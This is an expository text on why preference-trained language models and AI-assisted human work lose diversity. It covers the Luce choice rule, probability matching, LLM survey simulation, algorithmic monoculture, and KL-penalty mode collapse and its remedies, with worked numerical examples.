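Ordinary preferences can yield a varied response distribution without asking raters about similarity. Suppose raters choose joke $a$ over joke $b$ 60% of the time. The usual interpretation is that $a$ has a slightly higher score. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) instead interpret the votes as describing how often the rater would like to get each joke.

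Their interpretation rests on the Luce choice rule, an assumption from mathematical psychology. A rater has an implicit preference distribution $p^*$, which gives every response a probability, and chooses between two responses in proportion to those probabilities:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(a)+p^*(b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the only possible responses, their probabilities add up to 1, so $p^*(a) = 0.6$ and $p^*(b) = 0.4$. A model that matches this distribution tells joke $a$ 60% of the time and joke $b$ 40%. Ten jokes that split the vote evenly in every pairing would get a probability of 10% each, as in Model B.

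The Luce rule has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\exp r(y)$ in place of $p^*(y)$. If the two formulas agree for every pair, then $r(a) - r(b) = \ln p^*(a) - \ln p^*(b)$, and the scores can differ from $\ln p^*$ only by a constant. Dividing each $\exp r(y)$ by their sum therefore recovers the rater's distribution from a perfectly fitted reward model. With three jokes, if $a$ gets 60% of the votes against $b$, and $b$ gets two thirds against $c$, the probabilities are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, or 50%, 33% and 17%. Under the rule, $a$ should also get 75% against $c$, which a developer could check. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a reward model on 32,768 simulated comparisons by an artificial rater, and it recovered a distribution with two separate peaks.

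This qualifies the claim that preferences carry no information about diversity. Preferences over many pairs can specify a varied distribution as the target, even though each label only records which response won. But that distribution reflects the rater's preferences, not how varied the model's responses are. The proof holds however often each pair is compared, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. With unlimited data, the same scores would fit the votes whether the model told joke $a$ half of the time or 99% of the time, so the scores would not reveal how diverse the model was. A model that told only joke $a$ would fail the proof's condition, because the rater could never compare $a$ with $b$. Developers who want the mixture must also train the model to match it, since maximising the reward alone would favour $a$ every time.

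The Luce rule fails if raters choose whichever response is better. Suppose joke $a$ is worth 7.1 and joke $b$ is worth 7, and every rater can tell that $a$ is better. Joke $a$ gets all the votes, so the formula gives $p^*(a) = 1$ and $p^*(b) = 0$. The raters might all be glad to hear $b$ on their next visit, but they were asked only which joke is better. Likewise, a person who would like to hear $a$ on 60% of visits and $b$ on 40% has no reason to pick $b$ in 40% of comparisons.

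Even a real 60% vote for $a$ over $b$ has several possible explanations that would produce the same data. Each rater might want a 60/40 mixture and choose in those proportions. Or all raters might prefer $a$ but make a mistake 40% of the time, in which case none of them wants the mixture. Or 60% of them might always prefer $a$ and 40% always prefer $b$.

The rule also causes a problem for text because it assigns probabilities to exact wordings. If joke $a$ exists in ten equally good versions and joke $b$ in only one, evenly split votes give each version a probability of one eleventh, so the model tells joke $a$ 91% of the time. Individual long sentences also tend to have lower probabilities than short ones because there are far more possible long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a rater whose implicit distribution came from a model trained on long sentences. Under the Luce rule,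 this rater still chose short sentences over long ones 97% of the time. They consider this unrealistic and propose a version of the rule that adjusts for length, which reduces the figure to 5%. The target distribution therefore depends on how the developer assumes people choose, which cannot be determined from the votes alone.

### What disagreement between raters preserves

Dumoulin and colleagues also consider raters with opposite tastes. In their example, one likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee, and a developer pools their choices without recording who made them. A model fitted as if there were only one rater learns to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

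A version with three drinks shows how this can happen. Half of the raters rank iced coffee first, lukewarm second and hot last, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair of drinks splits the vote evenly, because people who like hot coffee prefer lukewarm to iced, and people who like iced coffee prefer lukewarm to hot. The Luce rule then gives each drink a probability of one third, although lukewarm coffee is nobody's favourite. In an experiment, Dumoulin and colleagues combined preferences from one simulated rater who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than the models that represented either rater's taste. When a single simulated rater liked both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to produce both.

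*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) deals with disagreement by training several reward models instead of one. Each reward model has its own ranking of responses and a weight. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that rank the first response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer $a$ to $b$, the reward models that rank $a$ higher must have a total weight of 0.6. The paper measures error as the average squared gap between this weight and the share of raters. A single reward model that always matches the majority's preference has a squared error of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ on this pair, while a calibrated group has none.

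This requires several votes on each pair and data that preserve the vote shares. Halpern and colleagues note that typical data sets record only the majority's choice, so a 60/40 split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. They used four data sets that let them reconstruct the shares, three of them with human raters. The average majority ranged from 63% to 84% across these data sets, so there was considerable disagreement. On new prompts, groups of just two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that always picks a winner could.

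A developer can train a separate language model with each reward model and, for each prompt, choose one of the language models at random according to the weights. With the 60/40 vote, users would get joke $a$ 60% of the time and joke $b$ 40% of the time, if each language model always gave the joke that its reward model scores higher. The Luce rule gives the same mixture, but here no individual rater has to waver between the two jokes, because Halpern and colleagues assume that each rater has a fixed order of preference.

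Different populations of raters can produce the same pairwise vote shares. Votes between any two of the three drinks would also split evenly if all six possible rankings were equally common among raters, but a third of them would then like lukewarm coffee best. Complete rankings would distinguish this population from the one in which nobody ranks it first. Ranking more than two responses can therefore provide more information about raters' tastes than pairwise comparisons do, but not about how often the model gives each response. Splitting the rankings into pairs for training, as InstructGPT's developers did, loses this extra information.

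Pairwise calibration does not guarantee much diversity across responses either. Suppose raters split evenly on every pair of the ten coffee jokes. Two equally weighted reward models match all the votes if one ranks the jokes from first to tenth and the other ranks them from tenth to first. If each of the resulting language models always tells its top joke, users hear only the first and the tenth. Two draws then give the same joke half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for Model B.

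The disagreement that survives is also between people. If every rater slightly prefers joke $a$, there is no disagreement to preserve, and a calibrated group of reward models unanimously favours $a$, even if every rater would be tired of it after a week. If 60% of raters like hot coffee and 40% like it iced, choosing a model at random produces variety that no individual asked for, and someone who only likes hot coffee gets iced coffee 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues also suggest letting users choose the model that suits them. The person who only likes hot coffee would then get it every time, as they should, but someone who slightly prefers joke $a$ and would enjoy a change would also hear joke $a$ every time.

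## How can the better answer every time add up to too little variety?

Choosing the best answer every time can produce too little variety even if nobody makes a mistake. A card game is the simplest case. In each round a dealer shuffles a deck that is 70% red and 30% black, and a player guesses the colour of the top card. If the player says red with probability $g$, the chance of being right is

$$0.7g + 0.3(1-g) = 0.3 + 0.4g$$

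The chance of a correct guess rises with $g$, so the best strategy is to say red every time, which is right 70% of the time. A player who says red in 70% of rounds, in proportion to the deck, is right only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), but their guesses show the deck's mix of colours correctly. Someone who saw only the best guesses would conclude that the deck had no black cards. The top cards of two separate rounds differ in colour 42% of the time, while the best guesses are always the same.

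Many people do guess in proportion, which psychologists call probability matching. A questionnaire item, *Probability matching vs. maximizing*, asks for predictions over ten shuffles of ten cards, seven of one kind and three of the other, with an imaginary $100 for each correct prediction. Always naming the more common card earns $700 on average, while matching earns $580. According to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009), people kept matching for real money even when there was no pattern to exploit, but many of them rated always choosing the more common outcome as the better strategy after reading a description of it.

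A player can always say red without liking red, because the common colour is more often correct. Typicality bias, which Zhang and colleagues define as a preference for typical text when correctness is equal, would lead to the same result for a different reason.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents face the same choice. Suppose 60% of the people who fit a description agree with a statement, and a model answers for 1,000 of them. If it always gives the more likely answer, it is correct for 600 people, compared with about 520 if it answers "agree" at random 60% of the time. But always giving the more likely answer makes the simulated survey show unanimous agreement.

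With several groups, the overall result can look right while the results for each group are badly wrong. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second agree with a statement. Giving everyone their group's more likely answer makes the first group agree unanimously and the second disagree unanimously. The total is still an even split, as in the real population, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that earlier work consistently found that simulated samples vary too little and flatten or caricature groups.

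The narrowness has persisted across several generations of models. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 people's birth year, gender and place of residence and had it answer questions from the European Social Survey. In one example, the average simulated answer for women was close to the real one, but the simulated answers hardly varied. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished experiment from 2010 in which Koreans chose instant noodles. The models reproduced differences between the experimental conditions reasonably well, but for the number of packets bought, none came closer to the human distribution than a baseline that pooled the human answers across conditions.

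Models match human distributions more closely when they estimate the whole distribution instead of giving a single answer. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the distance between simulated and human distributions was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with estimated distributions. The models were still no better than simple statistical baselines at predicting individuals. Similarly, a player in the card game can know what share of the deck is red without being able to predict any card. But as *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) points out, an analyst who needs one answer per respondent still has to turn each distribution into an answer. Choosing the most likely option again produces too little variety, and drawing at random lowers the accuracy for individuals.

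The calculation shows that accurate guessing would be enough to narrow models' answers, but these studies do not show that models give narrow answers because they are making best guesses. Preference training could have the same effect. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) considers it a plausible mechanism but says the existing evidence does not establish it as the cause.

### Why best estimates are too narrow

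Statisticians know a version of this problem for quantities such as ability or income. Suppose a school measures the reading ability of many pupils with one short test. On a suitable scale, ability has mean 0 and variance 1. Luck adds noise to each score that is independent of ability and also has mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2, twice that of the abilities.

If ability and noise both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, half the score is the best estimate of a pupil's ability, in the sense that it has the smallest average squared error. This is because ability accounts for only half the variance in scores, and a pupil with a very high score was probably lucky as well as able. Halving the scores divides their variance by four, so the estimates have variance $2/4 = 0.5$, half that of the abilities.

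This follows from a general rule, the law of total variance. Let $\theta$ be a pupil's ability, $X$ the score, and $m = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid X]$ the average ability of pupils with that score, which is also the best estimate. The error is $e = \theta - m$. At every score the errors average zero, so they have no correlation with $m$, and the variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(e) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid X]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\theta \mid X)\big]$$

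In the example, $1 = 0.5 + 0.5$, where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. Unless that term is zero, the best estimates vary less than the true values, whatever the shape of the distributions.

The deck is an extreme case because the player learns nothing about the individual cards. If red counts as 1 and black as 0, the best estimate in this sense is 0.7 for every card. These estimates have the right average and no variance, much like GPT-3.5's answers for women. But no card is 0.7 red, and a player who has to name a colour says red every time, which makes the average wrong too.

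In 1984 the statistician Thomas Louis considered how to estimate a whole population of such values, where the spread of the estimates matters as well as the accuracy of each one. He chose estimates that also have the spread expected of the true values. For the pupils, this means multiplying each best estimate by $\sqrt2$.

| Estimate of ability | Variance of the estimates | Average squared error |
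|---|---|---|
| Test score | 2 | 1 |
| Half the score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the score, times $\sqrt2$ | 1 | 0.59 |
| Random draw from the abilities of pupils with that score | 1 | 1 |

Drawing at random corresponds to guessing red 70% of the time. The random draw gets the spread right but doubles the error. Louis's approach adds much less error here, but it can't be used for the deck, where every estimate is the same and there are no differences to stretch.

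The best estimate depends on what it is used for. A teacher who wants to know about one pupil should halve the score. But suppose the school wants to know how many pupils have an ability below −2. The true figure is 2.3%, but only 0.23% of the halved scores are that low, so counting pupils by the best estimate for each one would miss nine tenths of them. The halved scores are all closer to the average than the original scores, but only because extreme scores are partly luck.

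### Firms that use the same algorithm

So far, one guesser or one model has made all the choices. People who choose separately can also get similar results if they rely on the same source. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model in which two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The evaluators make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

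An invented example shows how a better ranking can lead to worse hiring. There are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. The ordinary candidates fill the other two places in random order.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the first two people on one list. They miss the outstanding candidate only if the algorithm ranks that person third, so one of them succeeds 85% of the time. If both use evaluators, the first firm to choose succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the second firm has an independent ranking, with one ordinary candidate gone, and succeeds 70% of the time. Together they succeed with probability

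$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.88$$

The better algorithm has lowered the total from 88% to 85%. Neither firm can improve matters by going back to its evaluator, as its own chance of hiring the outstanding candidate shows:

| | Rival uses its evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and get 42.5% each, although they would get 44% each if neither used it.

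Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, the first name on either list is better, on average, than the second name on the same list. The firm that hires second then prefers using a new independent ranking to taking the next name on its rival's list. The second condition is that a firm hiring second with its own evaluator does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm prefers whatever its rival does, even though the total value of the people hired would be higher if both firms used human evaluators.

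The proof looks for a tipping point. Suppose the rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as an evaluator, the first condition makes the evaluator the better choice. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the algorithm is better. At some accuracy in between, the two choices are equally good, and there

$$U_A + U_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH}$$

$U_A$ is the average value of the person hired first when the firm uses the algorithm, and $U_H$ is the average when it uses an evaluator. Each term with two letters gives the average value of the person hired second. Its first letter is the method of the firm that hired first, and its second letter is the method of the firm hiring second. The inequality is the second condition, that the total is lower when both firms use the algorithm (left side) than when both use evaluators (right side). With an algorithm slightly more accurate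 than this, each firm strictly prefers it, and the total is still lower.

The losses in the paper's examples are modest. In one with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with evaluators. In another, with two firms, three candidates and normally distributed errors, the total is about 4% lower with the algorithm. The loss also depends on how the errors arise. It disappears under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to whole rankings, because the second name on a shared list is exactly as good on average as a fresh choice among the remaining candidates. With 15 candidates and another common kind of error, sharing a ranking can even be better than having two independent ones of the same accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring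 market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

Nothing in the hiring model favours typical candidates. Both firms want the best person, and they lose by giving up a second, independent chance of finding that person. This lowers the quality of their hires, which they could in principle notice by checking whom they had hired. By contrast, when many people write with the same language model, each text can improve while the texts grow more alike.

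### Writers who use the same model

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 writers recruited online. Each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The researchers randomly assigned 95 writers to work alone, 100 to have the option of requesting one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and 98 to have the option of requesting up to five. Almost nine in ten of those with access requested at least one idea. Another 600 people each read about six of the stories and rated them from 1 to 9 before learning whether the writer had used AI.

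The researchers also converted the stories into embeddings and compared each with the average of the others in its group, on a scale where 100 is the highest similarity. The table gives the differences from writers working alone, which are all statistically significant.

| | One idea available | Up to five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +0.21 | +0.31 |
| Usefulness rating | +0.19 | +0.45 |
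| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The increases in similarity are small next to the average score of 89.96 for people writing alone, though embeddings tend to give stories on similar themes high scores anyway. Doshi and Hauser compare the increases with the 8.10-point range among the human-only stories, and they equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Some later accounts mistake these percentages for the increases in similarity, which were about 1%. Doshi and Hauser say the result resembles a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the ideas but the stories as a whole are less varied.

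Raters judged the assisted stories more novel, so a conscious preference for the familiar does not explain their similarity. Each story could seem original to someone who had not read the others. The similarity more likely came from the ideas, since everyone with the same topic drew on GPT-4's responses to the same prompt. GPT-4's preference training may have made those responses more alike, but the experiment did not test that.

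Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, changed the source of the ideas. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the style of ten invented authors, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Pairs of plots in different authors' styles averaged 82.9 in similarity, compared with 91.0 for plots from the original prompt. Writers then received plots at random from this pool. Their stories were no more alike than those of people writing alone. The differences in similarity were −0.49 for one plot and −0.36 for five, neither statistically significant. A second analysis, which compared stories in pairs, found significantly more diversity with one plot. But there were only 97 stories, and no group in this experiment received the original, similar plots. The result is consistent with shared ideas having caused the convergence,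 but it is not a strong test of that explanation.

Other experiments have found the same pattern. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were 0.27 standard deviations more creative than people working alone, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The effect on diversity also depends on what people use the AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (2026), an experiment on writing metaphors, AI-generated ideas raised the ratings of most writers' metaphors but made the collection less diverse. The collection stayed diverse when the AI only refined the writers' own ideas.

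### When only some people use the model

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give formulas for what happens as more people adopt a model. If a share $x$ of people use it and the rest work alone, the average quality is

$$Q(x) = (1-x)\,Q_H + x\,Q_A$$

where $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the average quality of unassisted and assisted work. Diversity depends on pairs:

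$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + x^2 D_A + 2x(1-x)\,D_{HA}$$

$D_H$ is the average difference between two unassisted works, $D_A$ between two assisted works, and $D_{HA}$ between one of each. As the share of assisted works grows, average quality changes in a straight line, but diversity follows a curve because it is measured between pairs of works.

Suppose people left to themselves tell the ten coffee jokes equally often, with an average rating of 7, and a model tells everyone who asks an eleventh joke, rated 8. If two jokes count as either the same or different, $D_H = 0.9$, $D_A = 0$ and $D_{HA} = 1$. Diversity rises at first, because the new joke adds to the old ones. It peaks at 0.91 when one person in eleven uses the model, because all eleven jokes are then equally common. It falls to 0.725 when half of the people use the model, and to zero when everyone does. Average quality rises from 7 to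 8 throughout, because each person who switches gains a point on average, even after diversity has begun to fall.

Nguyen and colleagues collected scientific hypotheses and short stories from people working alone or with AI, and simulated different rates of adoption by mixing the two kinds of work. With a single model, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell as adoption increased. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the model's answer. Using five models and a range of personas reduced the loss of diversity in most cases, and several of the curves then peaked at partial adoption, as in the joke example. When the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text, the hypotheses were more diverse than those of people working alone, but the stories were slightly less so. The simulation doesn't account for people choosing whether to adopt the model, as they would in real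 use.

Incentives can change how people use the same model. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran one experiment with 200 people writing stories and another with 400 writing advertisements for a camera. In each, half the participants had access to GPT-5 Mini. Some could earn a bonus for technical quality, judged against fixed criteria, and others for being among the most original in their group. Unlike the extra point for originality that a rater might give a single joke, the originality bonus depends on what everyone else submits, so a writer cannot earn it with an unusual idea that others are also using.

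Among the people with AI, those competing on originality wrote more diverse advertisements. Their stories were also more diverse, but that difference was not statistically significant. They still used the AI but copied less of its text word for word, and the technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower. Even with this incentive, their writing was less diverse than that of people working without AI.

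## How does training turn a slight preference into near-identical responses?

Suppose a model tells coffee jokes $a$ and $b$ equally often before preference training, and 55% of raters prefer $a$. After training, it can end up telling $a$ 98% of the time, even if the reward model has learned the raters' votes exactly. This follows from the training objective $J(\pi)$, which is expected reward minus the KL penalty. For a single prompt, the best response distribution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

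$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,\exp\big(r(y')/\beta\big)$$

To see why this is the best, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln \pi^*(y) - \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \ln Z$. Putting this into the objective makes the reference model's terms cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

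$Z$ does not depend on the model being trained, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. Maximising the objective is therefore equivalent to moving the model towards $\pi^*$, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also explains. Whether the trained model should be diverse depends on how spread out $\pi^*$ is.

For the two jokes, the Bradley–Terry formula turns a 55% vote into a score gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$. Since the reference model tells both equally often, the odds of $a$ over $b$ after training are

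$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \exp\left(\frac{0.20}{\beta}\right) = \left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ these are the odds in the vote, and at $\beta = 0.1$ they are those odds raised to the tenth power.

| | Share of joke $a$ | Chance that two draws match | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| $\beta = 1$ | 55% | 0.51 | 0.99 bits |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 88% | 0.79 | 0.53 bits |
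| $\beta = 0.05$ | 98% | 0.97 | 0.13 bits |

The ratings are equally accurate in every row. Compared with an even mixture, always telling $a$ raises the average reward by 0.10, half the gap between the jokes. The KL penalty for dropping $b$ entirely is $\beta \ln 2$, which is 0.69 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.035 at $\beta = 0.05$. At the smaller penalty, always telling $a$ scores higher than the even mixture, despite the large loss of variety. Raters would still prefer the trained model's joke to the reference model's only about 52% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$.

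With more jokes to choose from, the same preference has less effect at a given $\beta$. If raters prefer one of ten equally common jokes to each of the others 55% of the time, and the other nine tie, the favourite makes up 12% of responses at $\beta = 1$, 45% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 86% at $\beta = 0.05$. Its share still approaches 100% as $\beta$ falls. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal responses about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

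*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof uses the fact that $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, but that probability can be tiny. At $\beta = 0.01$, the model in the two-joke example produces $b$ about once in 500 million draws, so no user would notice any difference from a model that never produces it.

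### Why a perfect reward model does not prevent this

The reference model in the example was neutral between the jokes, but real ones rarely are. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the trained model inherits the reference model's leanings even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training described above.) Suppose the reference model tells $a$ 90% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer $b$. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of $a$ over $b$ after training are

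$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 7.4$$

The model still tells $a$ 88% of the time, although most raters prefer $b$. At $\beta = 1$, the share of the time it tells each joke matches that joke's share of the votes only if the reference model is equally likely to tell either joke.

In the extreme case, the reference model gives one of two responses almost all of their combined probability, and the votes barely matter. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the reference model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were much more evenly spread. They are not certain of the cause but suspect differences in length, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities.

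This measurement does not show that the reference model lacked diversity. It compares exact texts, and a model that can write millions of different stories may still be thousands of times as likely to produce one of them as another. Preference collapse in this sense means that the votes have little influence on the relative probability of two texts, whether or not the responses as a whole are alike.

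Xiao and colleagues then looked for a penalty that would make the trained model's shares match the votes. Let $R(\pi)$ be a term added to each response's reward that depends on its probability. At the best distribution, moving a little probability from one response to another must not change the objective, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has to be the same for every response. For the shares to match the votes, $r$ must equal $\ln \pi$ plus a constant. Combining the two conditions gives

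$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big[\pi R(\pi)\big] = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}$$

The solution is $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi$, apart from terms that do not affect which distribution is best. Its average over responses is the model's entropy in nats. The new penalty leaves out the reference model and fixes the weight on entropy at 1, so an answer that gets 55% of the vote makes up 55% of the model's responses.

It also has the weakness of entropy rewards described earlier, because many bad responses can together take a large share of the probability. Trained with the plain version, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. The researchers therefore matched the votes only among responses that were likely enough under the reference model, and kept a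 penalty based on that model for the rest.

They trained both models on a public set of 112,000 preference examples and measured how far, on average, each trained model's relative probabilities for two responses diverged from the reward model's. In the comparisons they highlight, the new method lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Llama improved most at the reward scaling where standard training had done worst. At a different scaling, its divergence fell only from 1.53 to 1.33.

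Entropy, the researchers' measure of diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT in the same comparisons, while the responses became more than twice as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the restriction to likely responses may have reduced diversity. The experiment shows that a developer can bring a model closer to the reward model's preferences without making its responses more varied.

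### Reversing the KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. The usual penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the trained model's responses, so dropping a response adds little to the penalty. The reversed penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference model's responses and becomes infinite if the trained model gives any of them zero probability. Many researchers therefore expected the reversed penalty to preserve variety.

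GX-Chen and colleagues show that it can also have a concentrated optimum:

$$\pi^*_{\text{reversed}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant $\Lambda$ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When $\beta$ is small, $\Lambda$ has to be close to the highest reward, so the best response has a very small denominator and takes most of the probability.

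In the original example, with an even reference model and a 55% vote, the reversed penalty gives joke $a$ a probability of 81% at $\beta = 0.1$, 89% at $\beta = 0.05$ and 98% at $\beta = 0.01$. Responses therefore concentrate on $a$ more slowly as $\beta$ falls than they do under the usual penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, the model still produces $b$ about once in 400 draws, while under the usual penalty it would practically never produce it.

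Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the penalty's direction more importance, arguing in *The Choice of Divergence* that choosing a suitable divergence is a neglected way to keep reasoning models diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the strength of the penalty and the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities more important. The two-joke example is compatible with both positions, since reversing the penalty makes a large difference at a given $\beta$ but does not keep the model diverse as $\beta$ falls.

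If two responses have equal rewards, neither penalty changes the ratio of their probabilities. For example, the reference model might solve a maths problem by a common method 30% of the time and by an unusual one 2% of the time, and get it wrong the other 68%. If a program gives a reward of 1 for either correct method and 0 for a wrong answer, the two methods' shares approach 94% and 6% as $\beta$ falls. Both methods become about three times as common, but the first remains 15 times as likely as the second at every value of $\beta$.

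When the less common response has the higher reward, $\beta$ determines which of the two is more likely. They are equally likely when

$$\beta = \frac{r(b) - r(a)}{\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}$$

The model that told $a$ 90% of the time before training, although 55% of raters preferred $b$, would tell the two equally often at a $\beta$ of about 0.09. At $\beta = 1$ it mostly tells $a$, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it tells $b$ 86% of the time. A developer would need a different $\beta$ for almost every pair of responses to keep both common.

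GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose adjusting the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as an anchor $z$ the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response $y$ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$$

The extra reward exactly offsets the reference model's preference for $z$, so all good responses have the same probability at the optimum. If both jokes pass the threshold, the model tells each half the time, regardless of how the vote between them split. GX-Chen and colleagues report higher quality and diversity in tests on language models and on models that design molecules.

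The adjusted reward is still a fixed score. The variety comes from the entropy term in the KL penalty, which can spread probability across the good responses once they no longer differ in reward or reference probability. As under the Luce rule, a joke with ten good wordings gets ten shares of the probability.

### Dividing the reward by how common an answer is

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the probabilities change along the way. They consider a simplified model with one adjustable number for each possible answer, trained to maximise expected reward without a KL penalty. The ratio between the probabilities of answers $i$ and $j$ then changes at the rate

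$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $A_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ minus the model's current average reward. Because each answer's own probability multiplies its update, a common answer can pull ahead of an equally good rare one. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, a wrong answer has the other 20%, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers are 0.2 above it. The update is 0.12 for the common one and 0.04 for the rare one. This push weakens as the wrong answer disappears, because the correct ones are then barely above average.

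Sinha and colleagues show the effect in a grid where 35 routes lead to one goal and seven lead to another with the same reward. A program trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 routes almost every time, even with an added reward for entropy. That goal had an advantage much like that of a joke that can be worded in more ways.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for an answer by the answer's current probability. They estimate this probability from the group of responses that GRPO already draws for each prompt. If 12 of 16 responses give answer $a$ and four give answer $b$, and both are correct, each $a$ response receives a reward of $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$ and each $b$ response receives $1/0.25 = 4$. The total reward is therefore 16 for each answer.

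Like the score based on $-\log \pi$, the scaled reward is not fixed. But its average is the same for every model that gives each possible answer some of the time:

$$\sum_o p(o)\,\frac{r(o)}{p(o)} = \sum_o r(o)$$

The method works because each update treats the probability in the denominator as a constant, so the probabilities settle when each is proportional to its answer's reward.

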